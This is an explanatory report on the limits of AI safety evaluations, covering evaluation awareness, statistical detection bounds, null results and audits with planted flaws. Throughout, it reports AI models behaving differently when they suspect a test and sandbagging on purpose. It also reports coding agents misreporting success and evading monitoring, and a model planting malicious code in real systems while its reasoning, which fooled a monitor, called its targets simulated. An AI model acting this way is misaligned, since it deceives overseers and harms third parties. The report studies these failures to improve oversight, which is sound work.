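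A model can also recognise a test without mentioning it. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* cites AISI's results for Claude Opus 4.6, which identified tests correctly 80% of the time but disclosed its awareness in only 2.3% of interactions. Its predecessor's figures were 72% and 11%. An evaluator who relied only on the models' statements would have wrongly concluded that awareness was falling. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) has since reported that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening.

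Some developers nevertheless treat a model's mentions of being tested as a warning sign. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares safety evaluations with real traffic by how often the model mentioned being tested. The two rates were similar, except in a test of jailbreaks. The developers caution that a model's silence is not evidence that it is unaware of being tested.

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured recognition directly. It showed 12 models a mixture of 413 test transcripts and 333 from real use, and asked questions designed to make the models tell them apart. Each model's score was the chance that it would rate a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would score 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model in each company's family did best.

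Every model judged Claude Opus 4.5's transcripts to be the most like real use, regardless of who was actually using it. Li and colleagues found that such differences between the models that wrote the transcripts could change the ranking of the models that judged them.

### Recognising a test and acting on it

Li and colleagues measured only the ability to recognise a test. The evidence is mixed on whether recognising a test changes a model's behaviour. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites one experiment in which compliance with requests differed by more than 1% between settings for only five of 25 models, and another in which spoken awareness had a limited effect on behaviour.

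An agent's behavior in a test may depend more on what it thinks the test measures than on whether it knows it is being tested. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) examines how agents respond to warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks. All six models tested behaved less safely in evaluations than in comparable real use. Telling an agent that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference. Telling it the correct objective and telling it an incorrect one both changed its success rate substantially, in opposite directions. The gap between evaluations and real use was largest for the models that most often guessed the objective wrong. For example, an agent might continue despite a warning because it thinks the test measures persistence.

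peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, found a large change in the more worrying direction. In a trap that gave Fable 5.2 a chance to cheat, the model cheated in 34% of runs. When the prompt began with a line explaining that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour, it cheated in 7%. The same line barely affected Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the work very tentative, and chose this line because it had been the most revealing in earlier tests. It also hints at what the benchmark measures, so the result is compatible with Hsu and Arnesen's.

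Anthropic has stronger evidence of cause and effect from changing a model's internal activity. In a system card quoted in a forum post by Ivanov, Anthropic reports that suppressing one of the model's internal signals of being in a test moderately increased misaligned behaviour. Suppressing other such signals, or random ones, had much less effect. At least some of that model's good behaviour in tests therefore depended on recognising that it was being tested.

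It is often hard to tell how much a model's behaviour in a test depends on its suspicion that it is being tested. In a test by Apollo Research that OpenAI describes, GPT-5.5 had reason to think that high scores could lead its developer to remove some of its abilities or block its release. It still answered correctly, with no sign of sandbagging. But 52% of its reasoning records showed moderate or stronger signs that it suspected an alignment test, compared with none when the incentive was absent. It may have had no inclination to underperform, or it may have answered correctly because it recognised the test. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes a similar disagreement between AISI and Anthropic over whether better training or awareness of the test explains why newer Claude models behaved better in one of AISI's tests.

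cheema criticises Anthropic for publishing little or nothing about how awareness changes Mythos 5.2's behaviour, in size or even direction. That is a fair complaint, because readers can't correct for a bias if they don't know which way it runs. In August, Anthropic argued that evaluation awareness only partly undermines its alignment assessments. Mowshowitz replied on thezvi that it undermines them much more if the model is dangerously misaligned. A well-behaved model has little to hide in a test, so awareness distorts the result most in the case that evaluators are trying to detect.

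A model's awareness that it is being tested can also raise its scores on tests of ability. *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the model sometimes recognised a test of web research and decrypted the answers.

A model can mistake real people for part of a test. In July 2026, during one of AISI's cyber evaluations, Mythos 5 tried to plant malicious code through a real software developer who had nothing to do with the task. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes simulations that recreated the situation. In these, the model frequently gave invalid reasons for believing that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The paper therefore advises evaluators to take bad behaviour seriously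 even when a model seems to think nothing is real.

### Realistic tests and data from real use

The usual response to evaluation awareness is to make tests more realistic. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) used real conversations to simulate a model's release. On three measures of evaluation awareness, GPT-5.2's rates in these simulations were within a factor of 2.6 of its rates in real use. Its rates in traditional alignment tests were much further off. The simulations are a large improvement, but the model could still behave differently in them than in real use.

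Old conversations also carry traces of the model that first took part in them. Li and colleagues had models rewrite up to nine messages at the end of such conversations. The conversations that had started with a Claude model still looked more like real use than those that had started with GPT or Gemini. Old conversations are also private, as OpenAI points out, so developers usually can't share them with outside evaluators. Those evaluators then have to rely on the developer for the most realistic evidence.

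Developers can also build tests from past failures. After incidents with a model built for long tasks, OpenAI paused internal use of the model and turned the failures into new tests. Improvement on those tests carried over to safer behaviour in real use. Because this method relies on known failures, it gives little help with dangers that have not yet occurred.

Some evaluators study real use instead of running tests. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) examined 8,600 real sessions with coding agents. Agents seriously misrepresented their success in about 2% of sessions and seriously evaded monitoring in about 2%. One agent deleted a test it couldn't convert, then said it had converted the set. Data from real use avoid most of the problem of artificial tests, but they become available only after people have started using the system. They also cover only recorded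 sessions. For example, the contractor exchanges at Anthropic were real use, but they were missing from the logs for eleven months.

A model that misbehaves only when it is sure it is in real use would behave well in any test that left it in doubt, however realistic. *Plan B for Alignment* (Brazilek and Ornament, 2026) considers such a model and suggests making real use look more like a test, so that the model is never sure. That might restrain the model, but it wouldn't help evaluators find out what the model would do if it were sure. It could also backfire with a model like Mythos 5, which attacked a real person after reasoning that its targets were simulated.

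Each of these differences tends to make a test result either "too reassuring" or "too alarming". A result is too reassuring if the system in use is more dangerous than the test suggests, and too alarming if it is less dangerous.

| Difference between test and use | Likely bias |
|---|---|
| The test used an older, less capable version of the model | Too reassuring |
| The test had safeguards that some access routes lack | Too reassuring |
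| The test had no safeguards, but the system in use does | Too alarming |
| The test had fewer tools, a simpler harness or a smaller budget | Too reassuring |
| The test contained shortcuts that real tasks lack | Too alarming about ability |
| The model recognised the test and knew what it measured | Too reassuring about behaviour |
| The model misjudged what the test measured, or thought its actions had no real effects | Often too alarming about behaviour |

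## How small or rare a danger the test could have found

A test can match the system in use in every respect and still miss a danger that is too small or too rare to show up. How often this happens depends on the test's detection probability, the chance that it reveals a danger that is present.

If a smoke alarm fails once in 500 tries, an inspector who presses the button three times has a $1 - (499/500)^3$ chance of seeing it fail, or about 0.6%. A clean result is therefore almost no evidence that the alarm lacks this fault. He would have to press the button about 1,500 times to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure.

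Some evaluations compare two groups, such as people who work with an AI model and people who work without one. For these, the corresponding measure is statistical power, the chance that a study finds a statistically significant difference when a real difference of a given size exists. A difference is statistically significant if chance alone would rarely produce one so large. The smallest detectable effect is the smallest real difference that a study would detect at a chosen power, usually 80%. A study with an 80% chance of detecting that a model doubles people's success rate will probably miss the effect of a model that raises that rate by a tenth.

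### The rule of three

Suppose the invoice company runs its agent on 3,000 invoices and sees no wrong payments. The company can work out how often the agent could make a wrong payment and still have a reasonable chance of passing this test, but it can't conclude that the agent never makes one.

If the agent fails at a rate $p$ and the trials are independent, the chance of $n$ clean trials in a row is $(1-p)^n$. The higher the failure rate, the smaller this chance. To find the rate at which it has dropped to 5%, set:

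$$(1-p)^n = 0.05$$

Taking logarithms of both sides gives $n \ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05$, and $\ln 0.05$ is almost exactly −3. When $p$ is small, $\ln(1-p)$ is very close to $-p$. So:

$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

By the rule of three, if a test finds no failures in $n$ independent trials, $3/n$ is a 95% upper bound on the true failure rate. If the rate were higher, at least 95% of such tests would have shown a failure.

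| Clean trials | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures this allows in a million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 |

After 3,000 trials without a failure, the agent could still make 1,000 wrong payments in a million, or it might make none. The bound is the highest failure rate reasonably consistent with the result, not an estimate of the true rate. It also doesn't mean there is a 95% chance that the true rate is lower, because that probability depends partly on how likely failures seemed before the test.

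If the company sees no wrong payments, the bound for 99% confidence is about $4.6/n$. If it sees one wrong payment in 3,000, the 95% bound rises to about $4.7/n$, or 0.16%.

The formula requires the number of independent trials, which evaluators can easily overcount. If the company ran the agent 100 times on each of 30 invoices, it has 3,000 runs. But when the agent's success depends mostly on the invoice, the effective sample size is closer to 30 than to 3,000, so the bound is closer to 10% than to 0.1%.

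The $3/n$ bound also assumes that the grader detects every failure. If it detects only a fraction $s$ of them, the bound becomes $3/(ns)$. For example, if grading software misses half the wrong payments, 3,000 trials with no detected failures support a bound of 0.2%.

### When test inputs don't resemble real ones

All of this describes the kind of input that the company tested. The failure rate in use is an average over every kind of input that arrives:

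$$r = \sum_k w_k \, r_k$$

Here $w_k$ is the share of real inputs that are of type $k$, and $r_k$ is the failure rate on that type. Suppose all 3,000 test invoices were typed, but 2% of real ones are photographs of handwritten bills, and the agent misreads one in ten of those. The photographs alone produce a failure rate of 0.02 × 0.1, or 0.2%. This amounts to 2,000 wrong payments per million invoices, twice the apparent upper bound from the rule of three.

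Testing another 30,000 typed invoices would bring the calculated bound below 0.01% without preventing any of the 2,000 failures. A random sample of 3,000 real invoices would have contained about 60 photographs, with a 99.8% chance of at least one failure among them. The original test was large enough to find the problem, but it included only typed invoices. An attacker chooses the inputs most likely to fail, so even a random sample of ordinary invoices gives no bound on the attacker's success rate.

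Laboratory scientists know the problem well. In Batalis's example, a drug that slows the growth of two lines of lung cancer cells may not work on other lung cancer cells, and in an animal it may never reach the tumour.

The cyber incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems are a serious example from AI. Anthropic had never tested its models on a hacking exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no solution within its permitted scope. After the incidents, it built one, and Mythos 5 did something severely harmful, such as planting a malicious software package or breaking into a third party's system, in 82% of runs. Opus 5 did so in 31% and Mythos 5.1 in 33%.

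A behaviour that appears in four runs out of five is not rare. Three runs of the right exercise would have had a 99% chance of revealing it in Mythos 5, but other exercises could not be relied on to reveal it, however many times they were run. The 82% doesn't measure how often the behaviour occurs in use, because Anthropic's automated tester actively tries to provoke bad behaviour. The company doesn't know how often such conditions arise outside tests, so the $w_k$ for this situation is missing.

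### Reading a null result: 153 novices in a laboratory

A null result means that a study did not find a significant difference. It does not prove that there is no difference, though people often report it as proof. The largest public trial of whether AI models help beginners with laboratory biology shows why this is a mistake.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial with 153 people who had little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates. The researchers randomly assigned 76 to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet plus models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models ran without safety classifiers. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions in a real laboratory.

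The five tasks stood in for the work of making a virus from its known genetic sequence, but used harmless materials. Participants received objectives without instructions and had to pick the right supplies from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. They could try each task as often as they liked. The staff who judged the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

The main outcome was completing all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Four of 77 people in the AI group (5.2%) completed all three, compared with five of 76 in the internet group (6.6%). The difference was far from statistically significant.

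Hong and colleagues had expected the tasks to be much easier, with completion rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. About 75 people per group would have given them a 90% chance of detecting that difference. Because so few people in either group finished, the trial had much less power than planned. They calculated that it had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completion and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. Starting from 6.6%, doubling the odds means a completion rate of about 12%, and tripling them means about 17%. AI would have had to more than triple the odds for the trial to have the usual 80% chance of detecting the effect.

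Power is most useful for planning a study. Once the results are in, the confidence interval is a better guide, since it gives the range of effects that are reasonably compatible with the data:

| Outcome | Success rate with AI ÷ rate without | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 0.79 | 0.24–2.62 |
| Measuring small volumes of liquid | 1.05 | 0.89–1.25 |
| Growing cells | 1.25 | 0.97–1.62 |
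| Assembling DNA | 0.85 | 0.42–1.69 |
| Producing a virus | 1.54 | 0.72–3.29 |
| Measuring RNA | 1.58 | 0.57–4.43 |

Every interval includes 1, the value for no effect. But the interval in the top row also includes a 2.6-fold increase in completion with AI access, and the trial could not exclude a tripling of success at producing a virus. In percentage points, the interval for the core tasks runs from 9.9 points worse with AI to 6.9 points better. At the upper end, about 69 more novices in every 1,000 would finish because they had AI, an increase that someone worried about bioweapons would not call negligible.

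The secondary results suggest some benefit from AI. On growing cells, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded against 55.3% of the internet group, just short of a significant difference. Among the 128 people who kept up their attendance, the figures were 79.7% and 62.5%, a significant difference. The AI group also succeeded at this task about six days sooner. Some caution is warranted because Hong and colleagues tested several outcomes without adjusting for the number of tests, which raises the chance of a fluke.

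A more sensitive measure points the same way. Hong and colleagues broke four of the tasks into 22 steps and counted how many people reached each one. The AI group was ahead on 21. They also pooled all five tasks in a statistical model, which they chose after seeing how few people had finished. The model estimated that AI access multiplies success on a typical task of this sort by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62 and an 85.5% probability of at least some benefit.

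Hong and colleagues conclude that the models of mid-2025 "did not substantially increase novice completion of complex laboratory procedures". This accurately describes what happened in their laboratory, but it is too strong as a claim about what the models can do for novices in general. The results are compatible with 2.6 times as many successes, which would be a substantial increase. A better summary is that the trial found no significant effect on completion, could not rule out a moderately large one, and found some evidence of faster progress.

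The trial had limits besides its size. Participants didn't have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, and 40% of the AI group never gave a model a picture of their work. Hong and colleagues warn against using the results to estimate the worst case. The models used are now well over a year old.

These limits don't make it a bad trial, because it randomised people, registered its plans in advance and published the numbers that readers need to see its weakness. The practical problem was a wrong guess about how many people would succeed without AI. If 6.6% succeed without it, a trial needs roughly 250 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of the completion rate, more than three times as many as this one had. A pilot large enough to reveal the true difficulty would have shown in advance that the trial needed either to recruit another 350 novices or to count intermediate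 steps, which is much cheaper.

### Tests that are too easy

The core tasks in the biology trial were so hard that few people in either group finished them, which statisticians call a floor effect. The opposite is a ceiling effect, where a model does well on even the hardest tasks the evaluators have, so they learn its minimum ability but not its upper limit.

Before Claude Mythos 5 was released, METR (2026) tried to get a quick upper bound on the model's abilities by testing it on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks, including some about research and development. If the model had failed all 38, the rule of three would have put its success rate on similar tasks below about 8%. Instead, it solved some that every public model METR had previously evaluated had failed, and it generally did better than an early version of Mythos Preview. METR reported that it could not set an upper bound with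 these tasks and would need to develop more hard ones to do so.

Other evidence still led METR to judge that Mythos 5 was probably unable to fully and reliably automate research for frontier projects lasting several weeks. The model's scores fitted the existing trend in model capabilities, and a small amount of extra evidence from Anthropic suggested the same. METR had also seen the model sometimes misread subtle instructions in difficult tasks and, in an open-ended research task, make poor choices about which measures of success to pursue. METR added that a more confident assessment would take more time, more tests and more information from the developer.

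That judgement seems reasonable, but it rests on a forecast from a trend and on observed mistakes, which show weaknesses that better instructions or supporting software might fix. Evaluators can measure a limit only when the model fails a well-chosen set of tasks. When a model reaches a test's ceiling, evaluators should say so next to their conclusion, as METR did, because a reader who sees only "probably unable" would assume that the model had failed a test.

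Before using a set of tasks to establish a limit, evaluators can check that the tasks are neither too hard nor too easy. A weaker model should solve some of them, which shows that success is possible, and the best available model should fail a good number. If it fails only a few, the next model may solve every task, and evaluators won't be able to measure how much more it can do.

### Planting flaws to see who finds them

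The invoice company can use the rule of three to work out how many trials it needs, but not whether its staff would recognise a problem if they saw one. Many AI evaluations also depend on people recognising problems, because auditors question a model or read its records and look for anything worrying. No formula gives the probability that auditors will find a flaw this way. The most direct way to measure it is to plant a flaw, have auditors search without knowing what it is, and count how often they find it. Airports test their security checks in much the same way, by sending staff through with fake weapons.

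In 2025 Anthropic had human research teams audit a model it had trained to pursue a goal and keep it secret. It was hard to get a detection rate from this exercise, because a team that has learned the goal can't take the test again and there aren't enough expert auditors to produce meaningful statistics. In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025), Anthropic instead used AI agents as auditors, since they can start afresh as often as needed.

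An agent that could chat with the model, search its training data and examine its internal activity uncovered the goal in 13% of attempts under realistic conditions. It tended to fixate on its first idea. When Anthropic ran many agents in parallel and pooled their findings, the success rate rose to 42%.

Pooling helps less than it appears to. If the attempts were independent, just four would have a 43% chance of including at least one success. Either the agents tended to miss the same things, or the pooling step sometimes failed to identify the right answer when an agent had found it. Evaluators who use ten auditors with the same training and tools should not count them as ten independent chances of finding a problem.

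A different agent held hundreds of conversations with test models to look for any worrying behaviour. It found seven of the ten behaviours that researchers had planted, but with only ten to find, the 95% confidence interval for its detection rate is 35% to 93%. The agent also produced many suspicious transcripts for a person to review, so the whole process's detection rate depends on whether that person spots the important ones.

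A third agent built tests for behaviours that researchers had specified. In 88% of runs, its test distinguished models with the behaviour from models without it. Most of the failures involved a few subtle or rare behaviours. An average detection rate can therefore be high even when the rate for the flaws that are hardest to detect is low.

### The sandbagging audit

Auditors can also raise alarms about models that have nothing wrong with them. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) measured both kinds of error. The study came from the UK AI Security Institute, with colleagues from FAR.AI and Anthropic. One team prepared five models. Two deliberately scored below their ability on at least one test, and the other three were benign, although some had odd habits meant to arouse suspicion. A second team had to identify the two that were underperforming.

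This second team first had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and examine the models' internal activity. It then had another 80 hours, when it could also train the models on a few correct answers and see whether their scores jumped.

| | Before it could train the models | After it could train them |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbagging models caught | 1 of 2 | 1 of 2 |
| Benign models wrongly suspected | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
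| Correct verdicts | 1 of 5 | 2 of 5 |

Tossing a coin for each model would give 2.5 correct verdicts on average. At the end of the first phase, the auditors were confident that only one of the five models, Cedar, should go into use, but Cedar was one of the two that were sandbagging.

In the second phase, the auditors caught Cedar but dropped their earlier, correct suspicion of Oak, the other sandbagging model. Oak underperformed only on a set of hacking puzzles, and the auditors ran out of time before they could train it on those puzzles. Later analysis suggested that this training would probably have exposed the sandbagging. The chance of detection therefore depends on how much time auditors have as well as on their methods.

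The table also shows why a detection rate means little without a false alarm rate. An auditor who suspects every model will catch every sandbagger, but nobody will be able to act on the reports. Taylor and colleagues did not estimate a rate from their results because they had too few models and only one team of auditors. This was sensible, since a result of one out of two gives a 95% confidence interval from about 1% to 99%.

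In the study, training on a single correct answer from a test restored both sandbagging models' full performance on that test. Benign models sometimes improved too, so a jump in score didn't prove sandbagging. But the score after training is the better estimate of what a model can do, whether or not it was sandbagging. Taylor and colleagues recommend that developers use this kind of training before they rely on a result.

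### Do planted flaws resemble natural ones?

A detection rate for planted flaws applies to real flaws only if both kinds are about equally hard to find. Anthropic warns that they may not be, as do Taylor and colleagues.

Planted sandbagging could be harder to detect than sandbagging that a model develops by itself. Taylor and colleagues trained underperformance directly into their models, so auditors had no chance to catch a model reasoning about it in writing, as they might if the model had come to sandbag by itself. Planted sandbagging could also be easier to detect, because a model with its own reasons to hide an ability might adapt to the auditors' methods or resist training that would bring the ability out, which the planted versions didn't do. Taylor and colleagues therefore advise caution about their positive result.

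How people plant a flaw also changes how easily others find it. *AuditBench* (Conmy and colleagues, 2026) describes a collection of 56 models with hidden behaviours for testing audit methods. Audit success varied greatly with the training technique used to instil the behaviour. Some tools that performed well on their own failed to help when an AI auditor used them. Since detection rates differ even among planted flaws, the rate an evaluator measures on them is unlikely to match the rate for natural flaws.

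There is less evidence about natural flaws, and it is less encouraging. Anthropic acknowledges that its audits before release did not warn of misalignment as severe as the cyber incidents revealed. This case doesn't give a detection rate either, because the audits may have worked well on other problems. But it shows that success in finding planted behaviours in 2025 did not guarantee finding an important natural one a year later.

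Real incidents can serve as test cases once someone has found them. Anthropic checked whether a monitor that reviews transcripts afterwards would have flagged the three incidents it had studied in depth. The monitor would have caught two, but it would probably have missed the most serious one, in which Mythos 5 published a malicious package. The model's written reasoning repeatedly described its targets as simulated, and the monitor treated that as true. It flagged about 1% of the model's actions when the reasoning was included and about 50% when it was left out.

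Evaluators who planted misbehaviour without any excuses attached would never have found this weakness. Replaying incidents avoids guessing what natural flaws look like, but it supplies few cases, and all of them are flaws that somebody had already found. Using both methods is probably best, with planted flaws that vary as widely as possible in subtlety, subject and origin.

### Four out of four

The search that found those incidents also has a detection probability. The first scan, which led to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), had no chance of finding the fourth incident because it did not include the transcripts that contained it.

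The rule of three assumes that a scan recognises every incident in the transcripts it covers, so it cannot be used to estimate the maximum rate of undiscovered incidents from the later scan. That scan covered 481 million transcripts and turned up only the four known incidents, which under the rule would put the rate below about six in a billion. The number of transcripts is not evidence that the scan recognises every incident. The only direct evidence is how it handled the four incidents already known to be there.

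Let $d$ be the chance that the scan finds any one incident. If the four are independent, the chance of finding them all is $d^4$. Setting this equal to 5%, as in the rule of three, gives a lower bound:

$$d = 0.05^{1/4} \approx 0.47$$

A scan that detects only 47% of incidents would still find four out of four about one time in 20. Finding all four therefore shows only that the detection rate is probably above 47%.

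Finding no new incidents is evidence against the scan having overlooked about as many as it found. If the transcripts had contained two more incidents, each as easy to find as the known four, the chance of finding all four and neither of the two would have been at most about 2%, whatever the value of $d$. With one more, it would have been at most about 8%.

Both calculations depend on the four incidents being typical of the ones that matter, but all four arose in the same partner's misconfigured evaluations. Anthropic also knew about all four when it designed the broader scan, so they were an easier test than unknown incidents would have been. The detection rate for other types of incident could be far below 47%.

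More known cases could raise the lower bound. If the scan found all 29 of 29 known incidents, the bound would be 90%, and if it found all 59 of 59, the bound would be 95%. Instead of relying on real break-ins, Anthropic could write artificial ones of many different kinds, insert them into the transcripts without telling the people who run the scan, and count how many the scan finds.

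## When finding nothing counts as evidence of safety

Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts and found no new incidents. Many safety cases depend on treating such a result as evidence. Critics can reply that "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence", but taken literally, that would mean no clean result could ever count as evidence of safety.

### What the slogan gets right

Altman and Bland (1995), in *Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence*, objected to calling a clinical trial "negative" when it finds no significant difference between treatments. Their main example compared two treatments for bleeding from swollen veins. The researchers had calculated that they needed 1,800 patients but enrolled 100. The trial had only a 5% chance of producing a significant result if one treatment really was better by the margin they cared about. They still concluded that the treatments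 were equally effective, although their confidence interval allowed cure rates to differ by up to 20 percentage points.

By the usual convention, a trial also has about a 5% chance of producing a significant result when the treatments are identical. A result of "not significant" was therefore about 95% likely either way, so it gave doctors no reason to favor either possibility.

Altman and Bland also questioned whether a lack of evidence could justify inaction on public health. They cited the possible spread of BSE ("mad cow disease") from cattle to people and a suggested link between cot mattresses and sudden infant deaths. In 1996, the British government announced that BSE had probably caused a new fatal brain disease in humans. In 1998, an expert inquiry found nothing to support the mattress theory. Both dangers lacked clear evidence in 1995, and the slogan did not help distinguish them.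 It would have helped to know how likely the existing studies were to detect each danger if it was real.

The philosopher Elliott Sober argued in 2009 that the slogan "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence" can't be literally true. He thought it should be read charitably, as saying that absence of evidence is usually not very much evidence of absence. The slogan could also be a point about objectivity. People can agree on the chance that a smoke alarm with a known fault will sound three times in a row, but not on the chance that a scheming model will pass an audit, so a clean audit may reasonably reassure one person more than another.

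Logicians call the pattern "nobody has shown that X is true, so X is false" an argument from ignorance, and textbooks list it as a fallacy. Oaksford and Hahn (2004), in *A Bayesian approach to the argument from ignorance*, concluded that some versions are legitimate and that the textbook examples are weak rather than unsound. According to *There is More to an Argumentum Ad Ignorantiam than Epistemic Considerations*, people accept such an argument when they can add that if the claim were true, someone would know. If a timetable lists no train at midnight, there probably isn't one, because the railway would have listed it. The lack of sightings of Bertrand Russell's teapot orbiting the Sun is little evidence against it, because nobody would have seen it if it were there.

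For a safety evaluation, the valid argument is:

1. If the danger were present, the test would probably have revealed it.
2. The test revealed nothing.
3. The danger is therefore less likely than it seemed before the test.

The conclusion is only that the danger is less likely than it was before the test. A danger that was very likely before may still be likely afterwards. The first line of the argument also needs evidence other than the test result.

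### What a clean result does to a 10% risk

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the size of the change. Let $p$ be the prior, which is the probability of the danger before the test. Let $d$ be the detection probability and $f$ the chance of a false alarm when there is no danger:

$$P(\text{danger} \mid \text{clean}) = \frac{p\,(1-d)}{p\,(1-d) + (1-p)(1-f)}$$

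The numerator is the chance that the danger is present and the test misses it, and the denominator is the total chance of a clean result, whether or not the danger is present.

If 100 of 1,000 AI agents have a serious flaw, the prior is 10%. A test with a detection probability of 0.9 and no false alarms catches 90 of the flawed agents and misses 10. The 900 sound agents also pass, so 910 agents get a clean result, and 10 of those (1.1%) are flawed.

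| Evaluation | Flawed agents caught | Agents with a clean result | Share of these that are flawed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detects 90% of flaws | 90 | 910 | 1.1% |
| Detects 30% of flaws | 30 | 970 | 7.2% |
| Detects 90% of flaws, but covers only 60% of them | 54 | 946 | 4.9% |

A clean result from the test that detects 30% of flaws lowers the risk only slightly. In the last row, the evaluators have excellent tests but an incomplete list of threats, so their tests don't cover the flaws in 40 of the flawed agents. Making the tests perfect would therefore lower the risk after a clean result only from 4.9% to 4.3%. Extending the existing tests to cover every flaw would lower it to 1.1%.

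These figures assume no false alarms, which is reasonable if someone checks each alarm before believing it. *Scheming evals mislead in both directions* shows why this check matters. OpenAI's model o1 appeared to scheme in one evaluation because the detector had counted an empty file as a covert violation.

False alarms also make a clean result less informative. If the test that detects 90% of flaws also flagged 30% of sound agents, the risk after a clean result would be about 1.6%. If it flagged 90% of sound agents, the risk would stay at 10%, because flawed and sound agents would be equally likely to pass. A false alarm can also suggest that the detector is unreliable in general. The same researchers had found that models behaved about the same whether or not they believed they were being tested, but their detectors had performed so badly that they had to ask whether they could trust that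 clean result.

### Blind spots that tests share

Running more tests can make up for a weak one if the tests are independent. Suppose the invoice company runs five independent tests, each with a 50% chance of detecting a flaw. The chance that all five miss it is $0.5^5$, or about 3%. If the prior probability of a flaw was 10%, five clean results would lower it to about 0.3%.

But suppose a fifth of possible flaws are invisible to all five tests, perhaps because the company used only typed invoices and these flaws affect only photographed ones. If $b$ is the invisible share and $n$ is the number of tests, the chance that every test misses a flaw is:

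$$b + (1-b)(1-d)^n = 0.2 + 0.8 \times 0.5^5 = 0.225$$

The tests now miss 22.5% of flaws instead of 3%, and five clean results leave a risk of about 2.4%. A thousand more tests of the same kind would only lower the risk to 2.2%.

After five clean results, any remaining flaw has an 89% chance of being one that these tests can't detect. A sixth test with typed invoices would therefore have less than a 6% chance of revealing it, rather than 50%, and a clean result would reduce the risk only from 2.4% to 2.3%. A clean result from a test with photographed invoices would reduce the risk to 1.4% if that test caught half of the flaws that the typed invoices can't reveal, and none of the others.

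Software engineers have found it hard to make errors independent. In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson published an experiment with 27 programs that different people had written to the same specification. Designers of safety systems had hoped that such programs would fail on different inputs, so that the majority could outvote any program that made a mistake. In a million test cases, multiple programs failed on the same input far more often than they would have if their failures had been independent.

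An AI reviewer can share blind spots with the model it reviews. Anthropic, for example, had Claude review a large set of transcripts from other Claude models. If shared training gives them the same mistaken idea of what is harmless, the reviewer may overlook harm that the other model also failed to recognize.

### A billion hours without a failure

Some systems must be more reliable than any feasible number of tests could show. For software that flies an airliner, a common target was less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini asked in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993) whether anyone could know that a program met such a target before putting it into use.

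By the rule of three, showing with 95% confidence that a system fails less than once per billion hours would take 3 billion hours of testing without a failure, or about 342,000 years. Running 1,000 copies at once would still take about 342 years.

Littlewood and Strigini also considered an observer who begins with no idea of the failure rate $\lambda$ and treats every rate as equally plausible. If the program runs for $t_0$ hours without failing, the chance that it survives another $t$ hours is:

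$$\int_0^\infty t_0\,e^{-\lambda t_0}\,e^{-\lambda t}\,d\lambda = \frac{t_0}{t_0 + t}$$

Here $t_0 e^{-\lambda t_0}$ is the observer's revised belief about the failure rate, and $e^{-\lambda t}$ is the chance of surviving $t$ more hours at that rate. When $t$ equals $t_0$, the answer is one half. After 10,000 hours without a failure, the program therefore has an even chance of lasting another 10,000, but only about one chance in 100,000 of lasting another billion.

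An observer would have to be fairly confident at the start that a program meets the billion-hour target to end up highly confident that it does. That initial confidence might come from the programmers' methods, mathematical proofs or the record of similar programs. Littlewood and Strigini concluded that these sources couldn't justify such an extreme figure either.

AI developers face similar arithmetic when they set very low limits. Buhl and colleagues sketched a safety case that treats a one in 10 million chance of catastrophe per year as unacceptable. To support that limit by observation alone, a developer would need about 30 million years without a catastrophe, but developers replace their models within months. Testing can still rule out frequent failures, but a claim about very rare ones has to depend mostly on an argument about how the system works, such as why a model would be unable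 to cause the harm at all.

### The premise behind Anthropic's clean findings

Anthropic makes an argument of that kind in its August 2026 Risk Report. Claim 1 is that "models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities", meaning that they probably lack the ability to deliberately undermine the oversight Anthropic uses to evaluate them and limit harm.

Much of the argument about misalignment depends on the claim that misalignment would leave visible signs. For example, Anthropic cites the clean record of earlier Claude models, as it did for Opus 4.6. That record is reassuring only if misalignment in those models would have left such signs.

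The strength of clean findings as evidence of safety can depend heavily on whether a misaligned model could hide. Suppose the prior probability of severe misalignment is 10%, and Anthropic makes four separate searches. Each has a 90% chance of exposing a misaligned model that can't hide, and no chance of exposing one that can.

| Chance that a misaligned model could hide | Risk after four clean searches |
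|---|---|
| 1% | 0.1% |
| 5% | 0.6% |
| 20% | 2.2% |
| 50% | 5.3% |

These numbers are illustrative. Four more clean searches would barely change any figure in the table, because almost all the remaining risk comes from models that could hide. Better evidence about whether models can hide would change the figures much more.

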